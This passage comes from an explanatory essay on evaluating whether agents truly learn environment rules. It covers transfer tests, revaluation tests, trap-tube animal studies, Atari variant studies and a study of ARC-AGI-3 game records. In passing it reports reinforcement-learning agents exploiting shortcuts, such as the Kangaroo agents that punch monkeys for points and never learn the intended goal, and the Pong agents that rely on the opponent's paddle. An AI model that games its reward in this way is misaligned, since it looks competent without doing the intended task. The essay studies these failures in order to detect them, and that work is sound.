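*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, October 2026) examined what players knew about the individual mechanisms. The team asked paid participants to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. The dataset contains 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions matched to recorded speech. The team also gathered 250 published runs by language models, with and without special harnesses.

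Two of the researchers went through the games' source code and replays and catalogued 354 mechanisms, 320 of which a player needed to finish the games. They wrote each mechanism as a condition and an effect:

if C(x, a) = 1, then x′[V] = E(x, a)

Here x is the game's state, a is the action and C gives the condition under which the mechanism applies. V is the set of variables that change, E gives their new values and x′ is the next state. In the game BP35, for example, clicking a green support removes it.

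They then noted when each mechanism first took effect in a run and when the player first recognised it. As evidence of recognition, they accepted a correct statement of the mechanism, or a purposeful prediction, test or plan whose outcome ruled out the remaining explanations. They did not count triggering a mechanism by accident, following a forced route or completing the level.

By this standard, Opus's win on ka59 would not show that it had recognised what a click does. In the lever corridor, an agent would meet the standard by saying "pull works only in cell 1", but not just by pulling the lever and walking out through the door.

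Liu and colleagues counted a mistake only when a player accepted a false conclusion about a mechanism, not when the player was still testing a guess. They found 593 false conclusions in 119 successful runs by language models with harnesses. The models later corrected 451 of them (76%). The other 142, an average of about 1.2 per successful run, had no observed correction.

This extends the lesson of ka59 from a single level to whole games. An agent can finish every level with a false belief about a mechanism if the belief never leads it to a move that fails badly enough to expose the error. The uncorrected beliefs may have been minor, however, and some corrections may have gone unrecorded.

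In the human games, Liu and colleagues found only 15 false conclusions, of which people corrected 11, or 73%. The totals don't show that people form far fewer false beliefs than the models, because the models left written reasoning, code and notes full of definite claims that a researcher could check, while people often didn't voice a change of mind. People said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, without offering an explanation, compared with 29 times for the models. Liu and colleagues did not control for model settings, computing budgets or how much reasoning was visible, so they present the comparisons as descriptive.

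The successful runs also provide a check on the May audit, which looked mainly at failures. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with things outside the game in 25.7% of the human games and 21.8% of the successful model runs. One person playing BP35 thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it did not work. Comparing a new game with an old one is therefore weak evidence that a player will fail, though it is more worrying if the player keeps the comparison after the game has contradicted it.

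A player also doesn't need to know a rule exactly to use it well. In half of the human games, but only 14.3% of the successful model runs, Liu and colleagues found descriptions that left out details such as timing or distance. One human player of TU93 noticed that an enemy followed the player's path. They planned a detour to lead it away without working out how long it waited before moving. An evaluator who demanded a precise rule would miss some useful understanding, particularly in people.

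### How far to trust the records

Both studies relied partly on AI to read the records. ARC Prize used coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models it was auditing, although people checked the results. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also played some of the games, to help identify when players recognised a mechanism. They checked 100 of the resulting labels by hand and found 97 correct. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, which is low enough to identify broad patterns, but labels for any particular run could still be wrong.

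Missing evidence is a larger problem. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 public games, and Liu and colleagues found evidence that it had recognised 77.5% of the mechanisms it could have observed. With the adapter, it completed all 25, but that share fell to 41.2%. Only one of the 183 levels it completed with the adapter yielded evidence that it had recognised every main mechanism introduced by then.

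Astra probably did not understand less, given how much better it played. The adapter preserves reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read, so the public record probably omits much of what Astra worked out. With a record this sparse, an agent that knows a rule may be almost as likely to leave it unstated as an agent that doesn't. In that case, the likelihood ratio of a missing statement is close to 1, and its absence is little evidence that the agent doesn't know the rule. Liu and colleagues also caution that a lack of public evidence does not establish that a model does not know a mechanism.

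The records are more useful when they contain a correct rule that the agent later departs from. Astra drifted away from 55 of the 221 main mechanisms it had recognised (25%) with the standard harness, and from 4 of 132 (3%) with the adapter. The comparison is uncertain because what outsiders could read differed between the two setups, but it fits OpenAI's explanation that models were losing what they had learned. Opus did something similar in the ar25 run, where it found the movable axis and then followed invented rules.

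Even a complete trace would not show whether the written reasoning guided the agent's actions. An auditor can avoid relying on that reasoning by looking for moves that make sense under one theory of the game but not another, though such moves occur only occasionally in ordinary play. On the first level of ka59, for example, Opus's false theory and the game's real rules both allowed the same winning sequence.

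## Transfer tests: changing the environment to separate rules from cues

An evaluator can run a transfer test instead of waiting for the agent to make a revealing move in ordinary play. The evaluator changes the environment so that an agent that has learned the rules should behave differently from one that hasn't, then has the agent play the changed version.

### Choosing what to change

The evaluator first lists the ways the agent could have succeeded without learning the rules. In the lever corridor, it could have memorised ten actions or learned to pull at whatever is red. The evaluator then looks for a change that makes these methods fail but still lets an agent win by using the rules. The changed version should be no harder than the original, or a competent agent might fail it too. The evaluator also needs a control that looks just as unfamiliar but leaves the suspected method working,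 so every competent agent should pass it.

Suppose the evaluator places an ornament in cell 3. The agent can walk past it, and pulling it does nothing. In the control corridor, the lever is still red and the ornament is blue. In the test corridor, the evaluator swaps the colours. The agent has 15 steps in each corridor.

| Corridor | Replayer | Cue follower | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: red lever in cell 1, blue ornament | wins | wins | wins |
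| New colours: blue lever in cell 1, red ornament | wins | fails | wins |
| New layout: red lever in cell 2, blue ornament | fails | wins | wins |
| Both: blue lever in cell 2, red ornament | fails | fails | wins |

With the new colours, the cue follower walks to the ornament and pulls, and the door stays shut. The rule learner might also try the ornament first, since nothing in training showed that the lever's colour was irrelevant. But it then moves on to the lever and wins in 11 actions. The step limit therefore has to allow one wrong guess, and the evaluator should look at what the agent does after that guess.

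The replayer still wins with the new colours because the lever hasn't moved. It fails when the lever is moved to cell 2, even though the shortest win then takes eight actions instead of ten, so the failure can't be explained by a harder task.

These corridors rule out only the methods on the evaluator's list. An agent that uses the pull action in every cell from 4 to 1 and then walks right wins all four versions in 13 actions without knowing which object matters. A limit of 12 actions would make this agent fail but still let the rule learner succeed, since it never needs more than 11.

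Changing an environment's appearance or layout leaves its rules intact, so an agent that knows the rules should do well at once. If the evaluator instead changes a rule, for example so that a door opens only after two pulls, knowing the old rule is not enough. The test then measures how quickly the agent notices the change and adapts, and an early failure is weak evidence of what it knew before. Moving the goal can reveal what an agent pursues rather than what it knows, as it did when researchers moved the coin in the game CoinRun.

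### The trap tube

Animal psychologists met most of these design problems decades ago. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) tested four capuchins that could already push food out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole in the middle with a small trap below it. A monkey that put the stick in at the wrong end pushed the food into the trap. Each monkey had 140 trials, and three of the four performed at chance.

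The fourth monkey learned to avoid the trap, but it could have done so by always putting the stick in at the end farther from the food, which works whenever the trap is in the middle. When Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube upside down, so that the trap pointed upwards and could not catch anything, the monkey went on pushing from the far end.

*Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reports giving the original problem to five chimpanzees, two of which came to perform well above chance. A second experiment moved the trap away from the middle. When the trap was near the left end and the food was just to its right, the chimpanzee had to push from the left, which was now the end nearer the food. The two successful chimpanzees still chose correctly, so the distance rule of pushing from the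 farther end could not explain their success.

Avoiding the harmless trap in the inverted tube is weak evidence that an animal doesn't understand the trap. The animal gets the food whichever end it chooses, so even one that understands the trap has no reason to drop a habit that works. Adult humans also tended to avoid the inverted trap when the psychologist Francisco Silva and his colleagues gave them the problem. The likelihood ratio of needless avoidance is therefore close to 1. The same problem would arise in the lever corridor if the evaluator left the door open at the start. An agent that pulled the lever anyway would still win, unless the evaluator cut the limit to, say, five steps.

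Later experiments penalized the mistake by putting a working trap on one side of the tube and a similar-looking but harmless one on the other, a design that *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* adapts for dogs. In 2006, Amanda Seed and her colleagues tested eight rooks on a two-trap tube. Seven learned to choose the right side, and they still did so when a different harmless trap replaced the first. Seed's team then put both harmless traps in one tube and altered the tube so that one of them now trapped the food. Neither trap had ever marked the wrong side, so the birds had no familiar cue to avoid, and only one of the seven passed.

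That bird passed two versions of this last test. If each of the seven birds had a 5% chance of passing a given version by luck, there would be a 30% chance that at least one bird passed that version, but only about a 2% chance that at least one passed both.

Three of six New Caledonian crows solved a two-trap tube, and all three then solved a table whose trap worked the same way but looked quite different. But they failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a base to catch the food (Taylor, 2020). They seem to have learned that food is lost at holes without inferring that it falls. The passes and failures together are more informative than a single verdict because they suggest which regularity the crows had learned and where it stopped helping them.

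Animals may also fail the trap tube for reasons that have little to do with traps. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* notes that animals behave very differently when they can pull the food rather than push it. *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* reports that apes that moved a reward through a maze with a finger did better than apes that used a tool, and that the tool users failed to learn to avoid the traps. Following both the tool and the reward may overload an ape's attention. Parrots have failed most versions of the trap tube, and *Recent developments in parrot cognition* suggests that a preference for one side might hide whatever they understand.

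### Breakout and Pong

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) applied the same kind of test to video games in *Schema Networks*. Their program learns small cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans with them. They trained it on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They then tested it, without further training, on new layouts where objects moved the same way and rewards came from the same sources. They compared it with two versions of A3C, a neural network method that learns a policy directly. One version saw only the image, and the other also received information about the objects in it.

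| Breakout variant | Schema Network | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle | 35.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −0.1 | −39.4 | −17.5 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, so moving the paddle or adding a wall barely lowered its score. The comparison with A3C is less clear, because Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies used, and may have been a weak player even before the changes. Unless an agent is known to do well on some version of the game, an evaluator cannot tell whether it failed to transfer what it learned or never learned the game.

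Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem. They trained both systems until they stopped improving on a game in which six colours of brick earned a point and two lost one. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the bad bricks were on one side, so a player that knew which colours earned points should aim for the other side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, A3C with object information 1.6 and A3C with images alone −3.8. Scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points, but the Schema Network favoured the good side, as we would expect from a player that knew the colours.

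In Pong, the opponent's paddle is a hidden cue. The computer moves it to follow the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people could read as a tree of simple comparisons, and found that the Pong agent was comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. In a sample of play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

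Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. Both their readable agents and ordinary neural networks dropped to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the networks' actions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible, but could not show that the networks were using the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball.

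To test whether the game was too hard without a visible opponent, Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents that received no information about the opponent. These agents played well in both versions. The ball alone was therefore enough to win, and the original agents had failed because they relied on the opponent's paddle.

### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the approach to 17 Atari games with 32 changes. They mostly made the games easier or changed only their appearance. In Pong, for example, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. If an agent fails an easier game, added difficulty can't be the reason. They had to make the changes by writing directly to the console's memory because the games' source code is not public.

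To check that the changes were easy, they recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The final data covered 128 people. The table compares the players' scores with those of PPO and IMPALA, a learning method that used a more elaborate network here.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
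|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. Stopping the cars makes this trivial, but PPO still lost three-quarters of its score. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on the other two, including Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other networks generally lost more than IMPALA did.

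Some changes alter how many points are available, so Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play before comparing versions:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the agent's and the random player's scores in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the changed one. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's change is therefore (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or −85%, while IMPALA's is about −10%.

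The comparison with humans somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. People were also beginners with low scores, and a player who is already losing at boxing has less room to drop than one who scores 99. The averages are rough because only about eight people played each game. Still, practice does not explain why stopping the traffic would ruin the performance of a network that could cross a busy road.

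The drop to zero in Kangaroo should be interpreted differently. The player is meant to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Once Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys, such an agent could no longer earn points that way. Its score shows that its strategy was narrow, but it might never have needed to learn the rules for climbing.

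Each of these networks learned a single game from scratch, so the results reveal little about newer systems such as those that completed ARC-AGI-3. But they show that a network can score highly on even a simple game without learning its rules.

### Unfamiliar images or missing rules

The main objection to transfer tests is that an agent may know the rules but fail to recognise what it sees. In the Boxing test, only a colour changed, so PPO might have lost because it could no longer find its own boxer on the screen.

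One control is to hide the objects' colours from the agent. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that learned by the same method but saw each object as a plain block. One of these agents scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change. In River Raid, a new colour scheme cut ordinary PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, which is worse than random play, while the plain-block agent's score fell only from 7,958 to 7,850. Failures after a colour change are therefore poor evidence about whether an agent has learned the rules.

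In Freeway, by contrast, the same control shows that unfamiliar colours cannot explain the failure. The agent with plain blocks scored 33 in the original game and 0 with the cars stopped. But stationary traffic was still new to the agent, and its network may have responded badly to it even if the network contained some information about what cars do.

An agent with different inputs may also learn a different policy. In Pong, the score of the agent with plain blocks fell only from 19 to 12 when the opponent stood still, so this agent seems to have relied less on the opponent than the ordinary PPO agent did. An evaluator therefore cannot use its result to determine what the ordinary agent had learned.

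The control corridor, with a red lever and a blue ornament, avoids this difficulty because the same agent takes both tests. Suppose an unfamiliar colour confuses 30% of agents, whatever they have learned, and that these agents fail both the control and the version with a blue lever. Cue followers always fail with the blue lever and rule learners fail 30% of the time, so a cue follower is only about 3.3 times as likely to fail. But 70% of cue followers and perhaps 2% of rule learners pass the control and then fail with the blue lever, so a cue follower is 35 times as likely to produce that combination.

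### Redrawing a hidden property in every episode

A published set of variants loses its value once developers train on it, as Blüml and colleagues warn about their own. Evaluators can avoid this by designing a task that randomizes a hidden property in each episode and that the agent can complete only by discovering that property.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, set out three conditions for such a task:

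- success depends on the hidden property, so what works in one episode may fail in another;
- the agent can neither read the property in its instructions nor see it at the start;
- the results of the agent's actions carry information about the property.

The lever corridor would meet these conditions if the door opened only after a hidden number of pulls, drawn from 1 to 4 in each episode, and any extra pull locked it permanently. Any fixed sequence of actions would win at most a quarter of the time, while an agent that watched the door could always win within 13 actions. But a cue follower that pulls at the red object until the door opens would also always win, so the evaluator would have to vary the lever's colour too.

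EmbodiedLab, released in October 2026, applies the idea to 35 experiments in a simulated laboratory. An agent controls a robot arm, reads instruments through three cameras and receives a goal but no procedure. In 30 of them, it has to determine something specific, such as the concentration of an acid or the focal length of a lens. In the other five, it has to build or tune something, such as a bridge that carries as much load as possible.

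For the 30 determination tasks, the best fixed answer falls within the tolerance in only 4% of episodes on average. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of seven models, succeeded on 43.3% of these tasks, about 11 times that rate. Guessing is harder still because the agent must also cite instrument readings it took during the episode.

Across all 35 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 41.4% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol 25.7%. The other four models succeeded at most 8.6% of the time. To test whether the models failed from lack of knowledge or only from poor execution, Gao and colleagues took over parts of the work. They used five of the tasks for every condition except the last, which covered 27 of the determination tasks.

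| What the agent receives | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The method and formulas | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Every operation carried out for it | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| The method and every operation | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| The readings as text | 96% | 96% | 100% |

On EmbodiedLab, telling the models what method to use made no difference, but carrying out the operations for them greatly raised their success. Most of their failures came from slipped grasps, collisions and misplaced parts, so a low score is weak evidence that a model cannot work out what to measure. All three models did worse with both kinds of help than with the operations alone, apparently because they followed the steps without adjusting to the apparatus, such as by waiting for a pointer to stop moving before reading it.

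The result in the last row also limits what we can conclude from a success. When given the readings, the models nearly always calculated the right answer, so they already knew the physics. Each episode changes a quantity, such as the stiffness of a spring, but not the law that connects it to the readings. A model that succeeds has found the value for that apparatus, but it may have already learned the law from textbooks.

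## Revaluation tests: does learning one fact change behaviour elsewhere?

An agent can practise in the changed environment during a transfer test, so a fast learner may pass without having known the rules beforehand. In a revaluation test, the evaluator lets the agent discover one local change, gives it no practice anywhere else, and checks whether it now acts differently in other places where the change matters.

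### Stored values and recomputed plans

Revaluation tests rely on a difference between two kinds of learner that can arrive at the same policy. A model-free learner stores a number for each action in each state, based on how well that action has worked out. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and uses this to decide what to do.

A standard model-free update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

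Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent prefers in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Each update changes only the value of the action the agent has just taken. What the agent learns about the goal therefore affects the values of earlier actions one step at a time, and only when the agent repeats the moves that lead to the goal.

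Suppose that an agent in the lever corridor can see the door only from cell 6, and elsewhere relies on whether it has pulled the lever. The reward for winning is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. After training, the value of going left from cell 4 is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, because the reward comes on the tenth action. The value of going right is about 0.31, because the agent would have to turn back and need twelve actions.

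The evaluator now opens the door, puts the agent in cell 6 so that it sees the open door, and carries it back to cell 4. The rule learner walks three steps right and leaves. The model-free learner has taken no action since the change, so its values for cell 4 have not changed. It goes left, pulls the lever and takes ten actions. The replayer and the cue follower do the same.

With practice, the model-free learner would catch up. If it stepped right from cell 5 and found the door open, the value of that step would rise from 0.28 to 0.59. A later step right from cell 4 would then raise that step's value from 0.31 to 0.42, above the value of going left. The evaluator should therefore score only the first attempt.

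The door also has to be out of sight from cell 4. In training, the agent walked through cell 4 with the door open every time it came back from the lever, and it always went right. If it could see the open door, it could pass the test by repeating that habit. As a control, the evaluator can show the agent a closed door in cell 6. The rule learner should still go to the lever, while an agent that returns to the last place it visited would go right whether the door was open or closed.

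### Unrewarded mazes and spoiled food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a famous early revaluation test in 1930. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* describes how each rat ran a maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every time, while another group found none until day 11. On day 12, this group did as well as the rats that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until they found food.

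However, the rats had walked through the maze to reach the food on day 11. Some model-free learners credit every action on the way to a reward, so a single meal could have strengthened many correct turns. It would also have strengthened any wrong turns the rat made that day, which makes such a complete improvement harder to explain this way.

Jan Gläscher and colleagues ran a human version that avoids this problem. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they taught people which states followed which choices, and only then told them what the final states were worth. People therefore had to combine the two pieces of information to make good first choices. Model-based control dominated at first, but its advantage faded quickly once people began to play.

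Outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson studied in rats in 1981, makes a reward worse instead of introducing one. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a design in which an animal learns to press two levers, each for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. In the test, the levers deliver nothing, so the animal cannot learn from new outcomes. An animal that knows which lever produces which pellet should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness, while an animal with only stored values should press both as before. Because there are two levers, a general loss of appetite can't explain a preference for one of them.

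Animals usually pass this test early in training, but under some conditions they fail it after extensive training. They may still know what each lever produces but press it out of habit. A failure after long training is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a failure soon after the animal learns the task.

### Successor representations

An agent can pass a devaluation test without recomputing where its actions lead. A successor representation stores, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every other state if it keeps its present policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

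V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the stored forecast of visits to s′ and R(s′) is the reward there. If a reward changes, the agent can put the new R into the sum and every value changes at once. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that values of this kind could account for rats' sensitivity to devaluation.

The forecasts themselves are harder to correct. If the lever corridor's exit stopped giving a reward, an agent with a successor representation would immediately assign no value to walking to the lever. But opening the door changes where actions lead. The agent's forecast for going right from cell 4 would still include the trip back to the lever, so it would take the old ten-action route. An evaluator who changed only the reward could mistake this agent for a rule learner, so a good set of tests also changes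 a transition.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one test per lesson. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that produces a small revaluation on almost every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, while B does the reverse. In each state the person makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so there is always something new to learn.

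The informative trials are those where a person chooses A, lands unexpectedly in b and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner reasons that b has improved and B is the better way to get there. If both states were worth 0.5 and the win raises b's value to 0.6, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, while B is worth 0.57.

Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. Rewards made 14 of them more likely to repeat a first choice, as model-free learning predicts. Ten showed the model-based pattern, in which a rare transition reversed the effect of the reward, and seven showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid learner that mixes the two kinds of value:

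Q = wQ(model-based) + (1 − w)Q(model-free)

The median weight on model-based values, w, was 0.39, which left a weight of 0.61 on model-free values. Researchers still use this hybrid, for example as a baseline in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026).

A person with a low w may still know the rules, since experimenters in studies of this kind usually explain the transitions beforehand. The task measures how much people use the rules when they choose, and someone who knows them may find it easier to repeat the choice that was rewarded last time.

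### Habits that look like planning

The most serious criticism of the two-step task is that model-free agents can produce the model-based pattern, as Akam and colleagues showed in simulations. They were partly concerned that planning hardly helps in the original task, where their model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free agent on 55.8%. To give animals a reason to plan, they tried a simpler version with more reliable transitions and larger differences in reward. In this version, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

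But in the simpler version, even the ordinary model-free agent seemed to take the transitions into account. The option its values strongly favoured was usually the correct one, and correct choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare one without. The agent then repeated the choice because it had already favoured it before the trial. Akam and colleagues removed this misleading effect by including in the statistical analysis whether the previous choice was correct.

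That correction did not help with a cleverer agent that used the location of the last reward as a cue. It learned four fixed responses: choose A after a win in a or a loss in b, and choose B after a win in b or a loss in a. This produces the model-based pattern without predicting where A or B leads. Only the latest trial affects this agent's choices, so an analysis of earlier trials can distinguish it from a planner. Another agent combined evidence from many trials to estimate which state currently gave more reward, then applied a fixed response to that estimate. Its choices looked almost the same as a planner's. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but people typically complete about 200.

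This also weakens the claim in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that performing the two-step task requires an internal representation of the transitions. The paper examines Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. In the original version of the task, an agent can earn just as much without such a representation, and its choices can still look planned.

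These shortcuts probably don't explain most of the human results, because people have little time to discover them and already know how the task works. They are a greater concern with animals and artificial agents that train for thousands of trials. Experimenters can address this by occasionally swapping the transitions, so that A usually leads to b instead of a. The response "choose A after a win in a" then becomes wrong, while a planner only has to update one fact. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced such reversals for this reason, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version that signals them. An agent could still learn a separate set of responses for each arrangement, but it would have to track much more than where the last reward came from.

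### Local changes for artificial agents

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues adapted the idea for reinforcement learning programs. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, which at first give rewards of 4 and 2, so the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. The experimenters then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and train the agent only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave. Finally, they start it about halfway between the end points. An agent that has combined the new reward with what it knows about the rest of the environment goes straight to T2.

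The score is the amount of further training the agent needs, weighted by how often it fails:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in the i-th evaluation that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. In a small grid world, a program that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of 0, even when van Seijen and colleagues slowed its learning tenfold. Sarsa, a model-free program, had a regret of about 14,900.

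Having a model was not enough, however. Van Seijen and colleagues also compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead:

| Steps predicted | Regret when learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The program with the five-step model learned the task from scratch fastest but adapted worst, so an evaluator who compared only learning speed would have picked the wrong program. What happens five steps after an action depends on what the agent does in between, so the model's predictions were based on the old policy of going to T1.

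MuZero, a program that had mastered Go, chess and Atari games with a learned model, had a best LoCA regret of 2,240 on a car-driving task, which was better than Sarsa's 7,300 but still above 0. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, then tested two more model-based programs, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm with two targets and found that neither adapted.

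The reason was partly how these programs store experience. Both train their models on a large record of past play. When Wan and colleagues kept the old record, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When they cleared it, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) introduced a method that discards old experience only near the places where new experience arrives, and both programs adapted when they used it.

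Failing a LoCA test can therefore mean several things. DreamerV2 failed because its information was either outdated or lost. One of the simpler programs that Wan and colleagues tested had a model that could learn the change correctly, but it failed because it updated its plans only for the state it was in. Total reward can also mislead. Sarsa outscored two model-based programs after the change because it kept going to T1 for 1 point, while they wandered back and forth and mostly earned nothing.

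### Revaluation in words

For language models, an evaluator can describe the change in a prompt. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes six rooms in which room 1 leads through room 3 to $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to $50 in room 6. In the reward version, the prompt then raises the reward in room 5 to $100. In the transition version, the doors from rooms 3 and 4 swap destinations. Either change makes room 1 the better choice.

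Across several layouts, GPT-4 averaged 0.67 on reward changes and 0.60 on transition changes. It scored only 0.58 on finding the most valuable path before any change, so these results do not show a particular weakness at revaluation. They are not strong evidence of planning either, because a model that guesses between two rooms is right half the time, and one that switches whenever something changes would get both examples right. Prompts in which the best choice stays the same after the change would identify a model that always switches.

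GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about models that can now finish ARC-AGI-3. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how an agent trained only by model-free reinforcement learning could still behave like a planner. Reward training can reinforce thinking before acting if the thinking leads to better choices and the agent already has useful ways of acting to choose between. An evaluator therefore can't predict a model's result on a revaluation test from its training method alone.

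### When a familiar tool stops working

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, examined what reinforcement learning can change. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a tool usually removes an obstacle, such as a key for a locked chest. The key works 80% of the time, except in a few games where the lock has changed. In those games the key never works, but another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game.

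If a fraction ν of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after k failures is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν at 5%, π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so switching is better once π exceeds about 44%. The player should therefore try the key twice and then use the hammer.

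Before reward training, the models switched 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, which is about as often as these probabilities. Reward training made their choices more consistent. They then switched 10% of the time after one failure, when it was too early to switch, and 77% after two. Although choosing the key had earned most of the rewards, training did not simply make the models more likely to keep choosing it.

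But training could reinforce the switch only if the models sometimes tried it. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and it became even rarer. The method compares attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a success with the new tool. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

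In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on all nine of the tested obstacles or on none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reward training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Revaluation tests are meant to detect this kind of change in behaviour without fresh practice. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute it to a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. An evaluator could check whether the model has learned more than this skill by adding a third tool and showing the model, on one chest, which tool now opens them all. With only the general skill, the model would give up on the key but would not know which of the other two tools to use on the next chest.

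## Questions about the environment after play

A revaluation test measures an agent's knowledge indirectly, through how the agent pursues a reward. An evaluator can test that knowledge more directly by letting the agent explore and then asking it about the environment. An environment query is a question whose answer depends on how the whole environment works, not only on what happened in one run. The agent may answer in words, by choosing a picture or by acting, and the evaluator scores the answers instead of any reward the agent collected.

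Ideally, the agent should explore without rewards. An agent that earns points for reaching the exit has little reason to keep experimenting once it can win. The evaluator's later question may also overlap with what the agent practised to earn the reward. If the agent doesn't know what goal it will receive, it cannot memorise one winning sequence in advance.

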